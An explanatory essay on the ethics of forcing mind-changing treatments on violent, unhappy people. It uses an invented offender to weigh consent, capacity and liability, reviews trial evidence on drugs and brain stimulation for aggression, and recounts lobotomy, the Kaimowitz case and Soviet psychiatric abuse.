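# Changing the minds of unhappy, dangerous people without their consent

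## What is being asked, and what answers have been given?

Forced mind change is the use of drugs, surgery or other means to alter how people think, feel or behave against their will. Doctors and courts already use it in a few settings. Psychiatric hospitals treat some patients who refuse, and some jurisdictions make sex offenders take drugs that suppress the sex drive. Philosophers disagree about when it is right. Most of their writing concerns convicted offenders and draws on both medical ethics, which requires a patient's agreement for almost any treatment, and criminal justice, where the state routinely overrides people's wishes. The question is most pressing for people who are both miserable and dangerous, because the same treatment might help them and protect those around them.

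Karl is an invented man of 35 who is chronically angry and miserable and has twice badly injured strangers. He understands his situation and refuses all treatment. A safe procedure would cut the chance of his seriously hurting someone in the next ten years from 60% to 5% and raise his satisfaction with life from 2 to 7 out of 10. Nobody could know these figures about a real man, but stipulating them fixes the medical facts, so any remaining disagreement about Karl is about ethics.

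Of a hundred men like Karl, about sixty would seriously hurt someone within ten years if left alone, compared with about five after the procedure. The other forty would have hurt nobody anyway, so changing them would not make others safer, though their happiness would also rise from 2 to 7. The two reasons for changing Karl, that others would be safer and that he would be happier, therefore do not apply to exactly the same men.

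Whoever has power over Karl could release him and accept the risk. They could confine him, which protects strangers for as long as he stays locked up but does nothing for his misery. They could offer him a shorter sentence if he takes the procedure. The philosophers Pugh and Douglas note in *Neurointerventions as Criminal Rehabilitation* that courts and parole boards have mostly used such treatments this way so far. They could try to persuade him. They could place him in an artificial world that gives him the illusion of living well and contains nobody he can hurt. Or they could change him by force.

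People can be forced into treatment without being physically restrained. In *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention*, Pugh and Douglas (2016) distinguish compulsion, which makes refusal impossible, from coercion, which leaves refusal possible but makes its consequences worse. Guards compel Karl if they hold him down, while officials coerce him if they threaten his family until he walks into the clinic. If he says yes under that threat, his agreement does not count for much as consent.

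*Neurointerventions and Informed Consent* (Holmen 2021) describes two people who refuse an injection. Helena refuses one that would prevent her from developing multiple sclerosis. Andy, who is serving his third prison sentence for violent assault, refuses one that would make him less aggressive. Both understand the offer, and neither has been pressured. Most people think that a doctor who injected Helena anyway would wrong her. Andy's case is harder because his refusal mainly harms whomever he attacks next. Karl's case is unusual because it combines the two kinds of harm. His refusal makes his own life less happy and may also lead to strangers being injured.

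### The terms

A neurointervention is a drug, brain stimulation, surgery or other procedure that acts physically or chemically on the brain to change thought, feeling or behaviour. One example is methadone for a heroin user. Talking therapy doesn't count, because it works through what the patient hears and thinks. In the literature, a neurocorrective is a neurointervention that the criminal justice system imposes on an offender to aid rehabilitation. Dore‐Horgan (2022), in *‘If we don't have consent, we need to have beneficence’*, identifies two that have moved beyond the research phase: opioid substitution for addicted offenders, and sex-drive suppressants (chemical castration).

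Valid consent is agreement that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with capacity. Dougherty's *Consent* (2021) describes it as creating a permission for another person. A surgeon may remove a consenting patient's appendix, but making the same cut in an unwilling patient is assault. Under the ordinary medical rule, a Jehovah's Witness with capacity may refuse a blood transfusion even if the refusal kills her. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry applies this rule only "absent severe jeopardy for third parties", and Karl does put third parties in severe jeopardy.

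Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, people lack capacity if they cannot understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information, or cannot communicate a choice. A man in a manic episode may therefore be able to choose his lunch but unable to weigh the risks of refusing his medication. Kennedy and Davoren (2025), in *Neuroethics and treatment without consent*, add that the threshold for overriding a refusal varies with how much information the decision involves and how serious the consequences of leaving the illness untreated would be. Karl, as described, has capacity, and his bad choices do not show that he lacks it.

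Paternalism means overriding people's will for their own good. It is soft when their choice is not fully informed or voluntary, and hard when it is both. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry takes from John Stuart Mill, is a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge who shares no language with anyone who could warn him. Grabbing him to find out whether he knows about the damage is soft paternalism, while holding him back after he has made clear that he knows and wants to die is hard paternalism. Some philosophers accept only the first, a doctrine that Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, also calls soft paternalism. Changing Karl for the sake of his happiness would be hard paternalism, since he knows what he is turning down, but changing him only for the sake of strangers would not be paternalism.

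People are liable to a harm if, because of what they have done or threaten to do, it does not wrong them, though it would wrong others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of a man who sets out to murder a rival from jealousy. The rival can save himself only by throwing a grenade, and he does not wrong the attacker if he throws it.

An act is pro tanto wrong if one consideration makes it wrong, though other considerations may outweigh that one. A driver who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to help at a car crash does something pro tanto wrong but is right to do it. In *Punishing Intentions and Neurointerventions*, Birks and Buyx argue that mandatory neurointerventions are pro tanto wrong, which leaves open that some may be justified. In *Neurointerventions*, Vallentyne agrees only where neither past wrongdoing nor the prevention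 of future wrongdoing justifies the interference. Even then, on Vallentyne's view, the act could be permissible all things considered, for instance if eight billion lives depended on it.

It matters in practice which of these ideas a defender of force relies on. Suppose an engineer diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it kills one workman, who was not liable to any harm. If the engineer acted rightly, it was because five deaths are much worse than one, and many people think the workman's family has a claim to compensation. Similarly, if Karl is not liable to the procedure but the public's safety outweighs his rights, he keeps those rights, the gain has to be much greater than the harm, and society owes him something afterwards. If he is liable, nobody who carries out the procedure owes him anything for it.

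### What would change the answer

Small changes to Karl's story shift people's judgements a lot. One such change is to remove his two victims but keep the 60% forecast. Douglas (2014), in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, distinguishes interventions triggered by a crime from those that respond only to future risk, where a past crime matters only as evidence. In the original story, the state can point to something Karl did, and criminals already face coercive punishment. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* gives this as the main reason why forcing treatment on psychopathic offenders is relatively easy to defend, but adds that this reason is not enough on its own, since flogging is also a punishment and has largely disappeared because it violates the body. If Karl has never hurt anyone, the state can point only to the forecast. Pugh and Douglas concede that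 real forecasts of reoffending have limited accuracy and are likely to produce false alarms, but they also note that health authorities quarantine people who have done nothing wrong and may not even carry the disease.

Suppose instead that Karl did commit his crimes and has a psychosis. Voices tell him that strangers mean to kill him. He attacked his victims because he believed the voices, and he refuses treatment because he thinks the doctors are part of the plot. He cannot weigh the information, so he lacks capacity. In the United Kingdom, as Dore‐Horgan notes, anyone acting on his behalf would have to benefit him or serve his best interests, so his own good becomes a reason that others may act on. But he may no longer be liable. One leading account of self-defence ties liability to moral responsibility. It implies that people who threaten others because of mental illness, and are not responsible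 for what they do, keep their usual rights even if they will kill unless stopped.

The aim of the intervention is harder to see in Karl's case because the procedure makes him both less dangerous and happier. A cruder version might cut the danger to 5% as before but lower his satisfaction with life from 2 to 1. People who wanted to change him for the sake of strangers would still have a reason to use it, but people who wanted to change him for his own sake would not. Dore‐Horgan would rule out the cruder version even though public safety is the main purpose of neurocorrectives, because officials acting without consent should use only treatments that they can expect to benefit the person. Dore‐Horgan presents this requirement as a guard against abuse, without claiming that offenders have a right to benefit. Consent would usually provide that guard, but here it is missing, and the people being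 treated are often ones whom the public fears and hates.

Another question is whether the change to Karl could be reversed. The effect of a drug may fade when the injections stop, but a surgeon who has destroyed brain tissue cannot restore it. If the change turns out badly, or if the court convicted the wrong man, only a reversible treatment allows the mistake to be corrected. Douglas's challenge to the need for consent covers injected drugs and nothing more invasive, and he warns against reading it as a defence of imposing major surgery. But invasiveness is different from permanence. A technician can switch off electrodes implanted in the brain, while a single injection might, in principle, change somebody permanently.

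### The answers

Most positions in the debate are versions of four.

- Nobody may change a person's mind without that person's valid consent, whatever the danger.
- Others may make the change for people who lack the capacity to decide, and for nobody else.
- The state may impose the change on people who have become liable to it through their own wrongdoing, and only on them.
- Changing people is right whenever the results are better than those of any alternative.

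Douglas calls the demand for offenders' consent the Consent Requirement, and observes that both supporters and critics of neurocorrectives had largely taken it for granted. According to Holmen, Lando Kirchmair accepts no exceptions to it, based on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. Defenders of the requirement mostly appeal to rights over one's body and mind, or to the respect that even offenders deserve as rational agents. Writers who would allow force tend to start from the protection of the public and then argue that some offenders are liable to such force.

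Pugh and Douglas describe the plain utilitarian view, on which a forced treatment is permissible if it can be predicted to produce at least as much total well-being as any other course. They say this view has persuaded few people because it leaves no room for rights that limit the pursuit of the greater good. People who give heavy weight to results usually add limits of their own. They may rule out some means, however good the effects, or require that the harm to the person be in proportion to the threat.

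Here is how the four answers apply to three versions of Karl, assuming that no alternative to the procedure would have better results.

| May others change him without his consent? | Karl as described | Karl with no victims, only a forecast | Karl with a psychosis and no capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never without consent | No | No | No, unless a proxy can consent for him |
| Only people who lack capacity | No | No | Yes |
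| Only people liable through wrongdoing | Yes, if his crimes make him liable to this | No | No, if liability requires responsibility |
| Whenever the results are better | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Capacity and liability justify forced treatment in different cases. The sane Karl knew what he was doing when he hurt people, so he might be liable to forced treatment, but a capacity test protects him from it. A capacity test would not protect the psychotic Karl, though he might not be liable. Someone who wants to treat both men against their will, and to leave alone the Karl who has hurt nobody, needs two separate justifications.

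One position in between is the threshold view that Holmen describes, on which consent is necessary unless the harm a person would otherwise do to others exceeds a certain level. A terrorist who would kill hundreds of people on release is presumably above that level. A defender of the view has to say what the level is before we can tell whether a man with a 60% chance of badly hurting someone is above it too.

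## Can present treatments make violent people safer or happier?

No current treatment matches the imagined procedure that would cut Karl's ten-year risk of seriously hurting someone from 60% to 5%. If his attacks come at random but at a steady average rate, a 60% chance of at least one attack in ten years means an average of about 0.92 attacks a decade, and a 5% chance means about 0.05. The procedure would have to prevent about 94% of his attacks. It would also have to make him much happier, and researchers who study violence often don't measure happiness.

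*Neurointerventions for Criminal Offenders* (Tesink, 2025) suggests that advances in neuroscience may produce treatments for a wider range of offenders than those who now take sex-drive suppressants. It also cites reports that electrical stimulation has reduced aggression in forensic settings. The evidence varies widely between treatments.

### Drugs that lower testosterone

Gonadotropin-releasing hormone (GnRH) from the brain makes the pituitary gland release other hormones, which make the testicles produce testosterone. Older drugs such as leuprolide overstimulate the pituitary's GnRH receptors until they stop responding. Testosterone rises before it falls, and the rise may make a man more aggressive for a while. Degarelix, which US regulators approved in 2008 for prostate cancer, blocks the receptors instead. It lowers testosterone to castration levels within three days, without the initial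 rise.

*Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse* (Landgren, Malki and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of degarelix in Stockholm on 52 men with paedophilic disorder. Half received a placebo, and neither the men nor their assessors knew who had. The researchers scored each man's risk from 0 to 15, based on his attraction to children, sexual preoccupation, self-control, empathy and own estimate of what he might do. After two weeks the average score had fallen from 7.4 to 4.4 on degarelix and from 7.8 to 6.6 on placebo, so the drug accounted for a drop of about 1.8 points. The researchers had decided beforehand that a drop of 5 points would be clinically significant. The drug made a difference that large only among the six men with the highest starting scores, three in each group, and only after ten weeks.

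Nobody has yet checked whether lower scores on this scale mean that fewer children suffer abuse. Degarelix reduced attraction to children and sexual preoccupation but had no clear effect on self-control or empathy, so there is little reason to expect it to help Karl, whose violence isn't sexual. Of the 26 men assigned to the drug, 23 reported physical side effects, mostly reactions at the injection site. Two went into hospital with suicidal thoughts, compared with none on placebo. Longer treatment with drugs of this kind carries other risks. *Pharmacological Interventions in Paraphilic Disorders*, a 2024 review, lists osteoporosis as a common side effect of leuprolide.

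### Antipsychotics

Antipsychotics relieve delusions and hallucinations, mostly by damping the brain's response to dopamine. A drug that quiets the voices may remove the psychotic Karl's reason for attacking.

Few randomised trials have tested whether treatment reduces violence. Serious violence is so rare that a trial would need a very large number of patients, and aggressive patients are less likely to join, consent or stay to the end. *Antipsychotics, mood stabilisers, and risk of violent crime* (Fazel, Zetterqvist and colleagues, 2014) instead used Swedish national registers to follow 82,647 patients from 2006 to 2009. It compared each patient's violent convictions during periods on and off medication, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant in a person, such as genes or a bad childhood. Violent crime was 45% lower while patients were on antipsychotics and 24% lower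 while they were on mood stabilisers, though only patients with bipolar disorder showed the reduction on mood stabilisers.

The method cannot remove the influence of things that change over time. A man might stop collecting his prescriptions in the same month that he loses his flat and starts drinking again, and the drinking, rather than the missed medication, could lead him to assault someone. But Fazel and colleagues found larger reductions in violence at higher doses of antipsychotics, which is some evidence that the drugs themselves make a difference.

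*Associations between individual antipsychotics and the risk of arrests and convictions* (Sariaslan, Leucht and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to 2013. Among 74,925 people, arrests for violent crime were 43% lower during periods on antipsychotics. The reduction was 47% in people with psychotic disorders and 35% in people without them. By drug, it ranged from 16% for quetiapine to 62% for clozapine, which doctors reserve for patients whom other antipsychotics have failed. The two studies used the same country's registers and overlapping years, so the second is only a partial check on the first.

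Karl, as first described, has no psychosis, so 35% is the more relevant figure. If an antipsychotic really caused a reduction of that size, taking it for ten years would lower Karl's risk from 60% to about 45%.

### Sertraline

The trial whose participants most resemble Karl took place in New South Wales. Researchers had linked low serotonin activity to impulsive aggression, and sertraline, a common antidepressant, makes more serotonin available in the brain. In a small pilot study without a placebo group, impulsive men with histories of violence became less angry and irritable after three months on the drug.

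In *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)*, Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues (2025) tested sertraline against a placebo in 630 highly impulsive men, with a median age of 32, who each had at least two convictions for violence. Every man took sertraline for four weeks, then half continued and half switched to an identical placebo without knowing it. Within a year, 22.6% of the men assigned to sertraline and 22.5% of those assigned to placebo had committed a violent offence that led to a conviction. Serious adverse events were no more common on sertraline than on placebo.

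By week ten only 58% of the men were still taking their pills regularly, and by the end of the year about 25% were, although the researchers had planned for almost everyone to continue. The trial therefore can't rule out a benefit for men who keep taking the drug, but even the men who took it more reliably showed no significant fall in violent offending. Sertraline may have reduced domestic violence. After two years, 28.2% of the sertraline group had committed a domestic violence offence, compared with 35.7% of the placebo group. Butler and colleagues had not planned the two-year comparison, and the result only just reached statistical significance, so a new trial would need to confirm it.

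Some men in the main trial took only a placebo after the first month. Everyone in the trial received weekly phone calls, monthly meetings with a nurse and access to a 24-hour crisis line, and staff sometimes went to court with them. *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation* (Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared the placebo group with men who had left during or just after the first four weeks. After adjustment for criminal record and mental health, the placebo group committed 0.19 fewer violent offences per man in the first year and 0.37 fewer domestic violence offences. However, the men who left were not chosen at random. They had more often been in juvenile detention (35% against 21%), and they may have differed in unrecorded ways. If the support did reduce violence, the most useful part of the trial was regular human help, which is not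 a neurointervention.

### Electrical stimulation through the scalp

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) sends a current of one or two thousandths of an amp through electrodes on the head, usually for about 20 minutes. Nerve cells under the positive electrode become slightly more likely to fire. Researchers aim the current at parts of the prefrontal cortex involved in planning and self-control, hoping that better impulse control will make people less aggressive.

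Reviewers disagree about whether brain stimulation reduces anger and aggression. *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior*, a 2023 review of 17 trials, describes the evidence as promising. Denson, Choy and colleagues (2025) pooled 25 experiments in *A Meta‐Analysis of the Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on Anger* and found an average effect of almost exactly zero on anger and aggression combined. The experiments had 46 participants on average, and none was large enough to detect even a medium-sized effect reliably, so the treatment could still be modestly helpful or harmful.

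Only two of the 25 experiments involved forensic groups. One was a Dutch trial in violent patients who also abused alcohol and cocaine. *Transcranial direct current stimulation targeting the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reduces reactive aggression* reports that those who received real stimulation gave fewer aggressive responses. The researchers called the result a "proof of concept", according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Violence of forensic patients can be reduced by neuromodulation technique*.

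Lasogga, Hofhansel and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting aggression with prefrontal high-definition transcranial direct current stimulation*, tested a more precise form of tDCS on 41 healthy men. The men played a reaction-time game in which they chose how harshly to punish an opponent. Stimulation did not reduce aggression overall, but the men who received it reacted less strongly to increasing provocation. The most common side effects were tingling, itching and sleepiness. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, a 2026 review, describes the effects of tDCS as generally short-lived and highly variable between people. A volunteer's choice of a milder punishment in a game shortly after stimulation is very weak evidence about whether Karl would hit someone next year.

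### Electrodes deep in the brain

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes that deliver an adjustable electrical current to a chosen spot in the brain. To treat aggression, surgeons usually target the posterior hypothalamus, a region involved in wakefulness and stress responses. They have also treated aggression by destroying a small part of this region.

The reported effects of deep brain stimulation are much larger than those of any drug described above. *Multi-centre analysis of networks and genes modulated by hypothalamic stimulation in patients* (Gouveia, Germann and colleagues, 2023) covers 33 patients aged 10 to 52 from five centres. Drugs had failed to control their extreme aggression towards themselves and others. After the operation, their aggression scores improved by 75% on average, and 30 of the 33 improved by more than 30%. *Deep brain stimulation may be a viable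 option for resistant to treatment aggression in children with intellectual disability* describes a separate group of 12 patients, whose improvement lasted throughout the 18 months of follow-up.

We can learn little about Karl from these results, however. All 33 patients had an intellectual disability, which was severe in 82% of them. Gouveia and colleagues reviewed past cases and had no untreated group for comparison. Parents and other carers, who had good reason to hope the operation had worked, supplied the scores. Brain surgery can also cause bleeding, and stimulation can change personality in unintended ways.

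### Did the patients become happier?

Among the main studies of each treatment, only the degarelix and sertraline trials report patients' answers to wellbeing questionnaires. In Sweden, the men who received degarelix rated their health at about 60 out of 100 before the injection and 61 ten weeks later, while the ratings of those on placebo fell from about 61 to 58. With so few men, chance could easily explain the difference. Landgren and colleagues nonetheless found that 20 of the 26 men assigned to degarelix reported some good effect on their sexuality, and 15 wanted another injection. Some of them evidently valued the drug's effects even though their overall quality of life hardly changed.

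In the Australian trial, distress and anger fell by similar amounts in men taking sertraline and men taking a placebo. On a distress scale where the typical man started at 14, scores dropped by about 6 points on sertraline and 7 on placebo. Sertraline made no difference to distress, anger or the main measure of violence. Fewer than half the men completed the distress questionnaire midway through the trial, and those who did may have been doing better than the rest.

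The Swedish registers record prescriptions and crimes, so they cannot show whether anyone felt better. Trials have found that antipsychotics relieve symptoms and prevent relapse, so they could plausibly make a man both safer and happier if his delusions terrify him and lead him to attack people. This is less plausible for a man like Karl, who has no delusions.

Carers may also benefit from a treatment in ways that the patient doesn't. *Deep brain stimulation of the hypothalamic region*, a 2025 review, describes one small series in which aggression fell and the patients became easier to manage. In another, four of six patients slept more regularly, which was probably good for them, while one had worse headaches. A quieter patient might be more content or only less able to show distress, and a carer's aggression score does not distinguish these.

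### Volunteers and people treated by force

Researchers know most about the men who were most willing to cooperate, whereas Karl refuses all treatment. The men in the degarelix trial had called a national helpline because they wanted help with their sexuality, and only five of the 52 reported a conviction for a sexual offence involving contact. The sertraline trial also required informed consent, and the men who left before the main stage went on to offend more often than those who stayed. Within a year, 32.9% of those who left had committed a violent offence.

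Force might make some treatments work better. If a nurse gives an injection every few weeks, the patient doesn't have to remember a daily pill, and Fazel and colleagues found that violent crime was 40% lower during periods on long-acting antipsychotic injections. But nobody makes a long-acting injection of sertraline, so a court that imposed sertraline would have to make someone swallow a tablet every day.

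Forcing people into treatment could also make the results harder to believe. After ten weeks, 15 of the 26 men assigned to degarelix said they no longer felt attracted to children, compared with 3 of the 26 on placebo. These men had sought help themselves and had good reason to be honest. Prisoners would have an incentive to lie if their release depended on giving the same answer.

### Could treatment make someone more dangerous?

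Some philosophers would rather improve offenders' thinking than change their feelings directly. Drugs such as modafinil and methylphenidate can improve attention and working memory, and a man who thinks more clearly might see better reasons not to hurt people. This approach seems to impose less on him, since he still reaches his own conclusions.

In *Counterproductive criminal rehabilitation*, Shaw warns that such enhancement could do harm as well as good. Better memory and reasoning are as useful for planning a robbery as for thinking about whether robbery is wrong. They could let offenders commit crimes they couldn't before, help them avoid being caught, and make punishment less of a deterrent. Shaw accepts that there is no direct evidence of this yet, and cites some evidence that methylphenidate reduces reoffending among violent offenders with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

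How serious the danger is probably depends on why a person is violent. Someone who lashes out and then regrets it might do better with more self-control, while someone who enjoys hurting people might use it to wait until there are no witnesses. *Prefrontal tDCS modulates risk-taking in male violent offenders* (2024) describes an experiment in which stimulation improved the decisions of 22 violent offenders in a gambling-like game, where better decisions earn more money. That kind of improvement could help a person pursue harmful goals as well as harmless ones.

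Ordinary rehabilitation can backfire too. Shaw cites a 2017 Ministry of Justice study in which sex offenders who took part in a treatment programme in English and Welsh prisons reoffended more often than comparable offenders who did not. Flaws in the comparison might explain the result. Shaw argues that if the programme did increase reoffending, the state bears some responsibility for the extra crimes, which it would not if it had merely failed to prevent them.

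### How well can anyone predict violence?

Anyone who wants to treat dangerous people has to identify them first. Researchers usually judge a risk assessment tool by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who went on to offend a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1.

*Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested a tool called OxRec, which uses criminal history along with clinical and social information. Among 1,770 people leaving prison, 31% reoffended within one year and 43% within two. The AUC was 0.71, which is typical of the field. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, a review of 36 studies covering 597,665 people, found AUCs between 0.57 and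 0.75 in the larger independent studies. It also found that researchers had reported false positives poorly, meaning people whom a tool labels dangerous but who do not offend.

In *The Risk Screener Violence (RS-V)*, a study of a prison screening tool, researchers rated 12% of prisoners as a serious concern, the highest category. Within the next four months, 31.8% of those prisoners were violent, so about two in three were not. Only 4.3% of the prisoners rated as being of little concern were violent, but this group was so large that it contained more than a quarter of all the violent prisoners.

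In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people will commit a violent offence, and a test correctly classifies 70% of those who will and 70% of those who won't. This is slightly more accurate than a tool with an AUC of 0.71 would usually be. The test would correctly flag 70 people and wrongly flag 270, because people who won't offend far outnumber those who will.

| | Flagged as dangerous | Not flagged | Total |
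|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Will offend | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Will not offend | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The test flags 340 people, and 270 of them (79%) would never have offended. Most flags are wrong because harmless people outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so a 30% error rate among the harmless produces more flags than a 70% success rate among the dangerous. A test that was right 90% of the time would still be wrong about half of the people it flagged. In a more violent population, where 430 of the 1,000 were going to offend, only 36% of the people flagged by the original test would be false positives.

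Suppose officials forced treatment on all 340 people, and it stopped 43% of the future offenders among them, a figure taken from the Swedish antipsychotic study. The treatment would stop about 30 people from offending, or one for roughly every eleven treated. Another 40 would offend despite the treatment, and the 30 future offenders whom the test missed would not be treated.

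## What happened when minds were changed by force, and what does the law allow now?

Doctors have believed before that they could calm unhappy or dangerous people by acting directly on the brain. In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began treating asylum patients in Lisbon by having a surgeon damage nerve fibres behind the forehead. He thought tormenting ideas depended on fixed connections between brain cells, and that cutting those connections would free the patient. He soon reported that of his first 20 patients, 7 had recovered, 7 had improved and 6 were unchanged, but he had followed them only briefly and had no untreated group for comparison. In 1949 he shared a Nobel Prize for the operation, which became known as lobotomy.

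Walter Freeman and James Watts performed the first American lobotomy in 1936. Freeman later devised a quicker version, in which he pushed a pick through the bone above each eye, and American doctors eventually lobotomised roughly 40,000 to 50,000 people. State hospitals were badly overcrowded, and many patients were easier to look after once lobotomised. Some went home. But Gold records in a legal note that many lobotomies caused emotional disturbances and impaired judgment. Joseph Kennedy arranged one in 1941 for his daughter Rosemary, aged 23, who lost much of her speech and needed care for the rest of her life. In 1960 Freeman lobotomised Howard Dully, a 12-year-old boy whose stepmother had complained that he was defiant.

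Antipsychotic drugs replaced most lobotomies from the mid-1950s. Surgeons who still operated aimed at smaller targets, such as the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and aggression. By the early 1970s they were performing several hundred psychosurgical operations a year in the United States, according to Gold. In *Violence and the Brain* (1970), the neurosurgeon Vernon Mark and the psychiatrist Frank Ervin proposed such surgery for some violent people. They described a patient, "Thomas R.", whom they calmed by passing current through electrodes in his brain. While calm, he agreed to let them destroy part of his amygdala. Twelve hours later the effect had worn off and he furiously refused, and they spent weeks persuading him again. They reported that his rages stopped after the operation. Peter Breggin, a psychiatrist who campaigned against psychosurgery, later reported that Thomas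 was confused and unable to work.

### A signed consent form in Michigan

The best-known American ruling on brain surgery for violence is the Wayne County Circuit Court's *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973). It concerned a man known in court as John Doe, who was a patient in a state mental hospital when prosecutors charged him with murdering and raping a student nurse. In 1955 a judge committed him to another hospital as a "criminal sexual psychopath" without trying him for the crime. He had been there for 17 years when two doctors at the Lafayette Clinic, Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, chose him for a study of uncontrollable aggression funded by the state legislature. They had planned to study 24 men, comparing amygdala surgery with a drug that acts against male hormones. Doe was the only suitable candidate they could find for the surgery, and Rodin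 prepared to go ahead with him alone.

Doe and his parents signed a consent form. A committee of three approved the science, and a second committee, made up of a law professor, a priest and an accountant, approved the consent. Rodin was about to have electrodes put into Doe's brain in January 1973 when a lawyer, Gabe Kaimowitz, heard of the plan, told the *Detroit Free Press* and went to court. The state stopped the funding. In March the judges ruled that Doe's detention was unconstitutional, and after hearing evidence about his current condition they ordered his release. Doe was the only man in the state's hospitals whom the researchers had thought suitable for the surgery. He went free without it, and withdrew his consent once he no longer needed the operation to get out.

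The judges still ruled on the surgery, because the clinic could have revived the project. They drew on the Nuremberg Code, ten rules for experiments on human beings that American judges had set out in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors. The court held that consent must be competent, knowing and voluntary. It found that a patient confined against his will could not reliably meet any of these conditions for experimental psychosurgery.

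- **Competent.** Such a patient might be intelligent enough to follow the explanation. But staff had made almost every decision for Doe for 17 years, and he testified how extraordinary it was for a doctor to ask what he wanted. The judges thought that this kind of life weakens a person's ability to make such a serious choice.
- **Knowing.** Doctors understood so little about the surgery's effects that nobody could have told Doe what he was agreeing to.
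- **Voluntary.** His release might depend on pleasing the staff, who also decided whether he could have a lamp in his room or picnic with his family in the grounds. He had agreed partly to show that he was cooperative.

The judges held that a guardian could not consent to surgery that the patient himself was legally unable to accept. They also reasoned that the First Amendment's protection of the expression of ideas would be worthless if the government could destroy a person's ability to have them, and this surgery often blunted emotion and memory. There was little benefit to weigh against the harm, since every witness agreed that the surgery gave no assurance that a dangerously violent person could return to the community, and operations on the amygdala sometimes made patients' rage worse.

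The ruling was narrow, however, because the Wayne County Circuit Court accepted that involuntarily detained patients could consent to established brain operations. Its decision must therefore have depended largely on the danger, permanence and uncertainty of the experiment, since if confinement alone made consent worthless, patients could not have consented to established operations either. (Whether a prisoner's agreement to ordinary treatment is morally valid is a separate question.) A trial court's decision does not bind other courts, but Californian appeal judges called this one "instructive and persuasive" in *Aden v. Younger* (1976), when they reviewed their state's consent rules for psychosurgery.

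### Dissent as a diagnosis

The Soviet Union banned lobotomy in 1950, but its psychiatrists became notorious for diagnosing dissidents as mentally ill. Andrei Snezhnevsky, the country's most influential psychiatrist, taught that schizophrenia could develop so slowly that a person seemed almost normal for years. The supposed signs of this "sluggish schizophrenia" included stubbornness, conflict with authority and a desire to reform society. The secret police, the KGB, could arrest a critic for anti-Soviet agitation and send him to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow for examination. If psychiatrists there found him not responsible for his actions, a court could confine him indefinitely in a special hospital run by the interior ministry. Staff in these hospitals gave some dissidents heavy doses of antipsychotics, or injected them with sulphur in oil, which causes fever and severe pain.

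Pyotr Grigorenko, a major general who had spoken up for the exiled Crimean Tatars, went through this process twice. After his second arrest, in 1969, psychiatrists in Tashkent examined him and found him sane. The authorities then sent him to the Serbsky Institute, where a second panel found him paranoid and treated his ideas about political reform as a symptom. He remained in psychiatric hospitals until 1974. American psychiatrists examined him in 1979, after he had emigrated, and found no mental illness. Semyon Gluzman, a young Soviet psychiatrist who had reached the same conclusion from the records, spent seven years in a labour camp and three in exile.

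Robert van Voren, who campaigned against these abuses for decades, estimates that psychiatric hospitals held about a third of Soviet political prisoners in the 1970s and 1980s. The World Psychiatric Association condemned the practice in 1977 by 90 votes to 88. The Soviet psychiatrists' society left the association in 1983, when it faced expulsion, and returned in 1989 after admitting that psychiatry had been misused for political reasons.

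Some of the psychiatrists involved were probably sincere. When the World Health Organization compared diagnoses in nine countries around 1970, its centres in Moscow and Washington both used unusually broad concepts of schizophrenia. A doctor who had learned to look for slow, hidden illness might honestly have seen it in a general who gave up his career to protest. If the accepted diagnosis already covered the people the KGB wanted to silence, it didn't need every doctor to lie.

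### The argument from abuse of power

These cases support an argument against letting anyone change Karl by force, however good the procedure. The people who decide who is ill or dangerous have their own interests. Hospital managers wanted quieter wards, Moniz and Freeman wanted recognition, the Michigan researchers needed a subject, and the KGB wanted to silence dissidents. Their standards also reflect their society. In *Mind, machine, and the law*, Bariffi (2026) asks who gets to define normal cognition and acceptable behaviour, and points out that asylums justified lobotomy and forced electroconvulsive therapy as care.

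People who are wrongly treated may struggle to object. Doctors can read a patient's protests as signs of illness, as they did with Grigorenko. The treatment may also remove the will to protest. A wrongly imprisoned man can keep writing to lawyers for years, but surgery that blunts a patient's emotions may stop him caring whether he was wronged.

Many of the mistakes would also go unnoticed. If officials changed a hundred men like Karl, the forty who would have hurt nobody anyway would look like successes. But if officials released one man who then killed somebody, the newspapers would ask who had let him out. Even honest officials would therefore have a reason to treat too many people.

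Defenders of forced treatment can reply that the record condemns bad institutions and bad medicine, but not every use of force. Lobotomy was crude and poorly tested. Grigorenko was neither ill nor violent. Governments have also filled prisons with dissidents, but few people conclude that murderers shouldn't be imprisoned. Refusing to change people also does not protect them from abuse if the alternative is to lock them up indefinitely. The state had confined Doe for 17 years without a trial before anyone proposed surgery.

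This reply seems right about Karl. The description of his case rules out bad medicine, and if we also suppose that the people in charge are honest, nothing that happened in Lisbon, Michigan or Moscow shows that changing him would be wrong. The reply is much weaker as a defence of an actual policy, because people at the time often could not tell that the medicine or the institution was bad. Moniz won the Nobel Prize, and Michigan had an elected legislature, independent courts and two review committees, yet an outsider still had to stop the surgery there.

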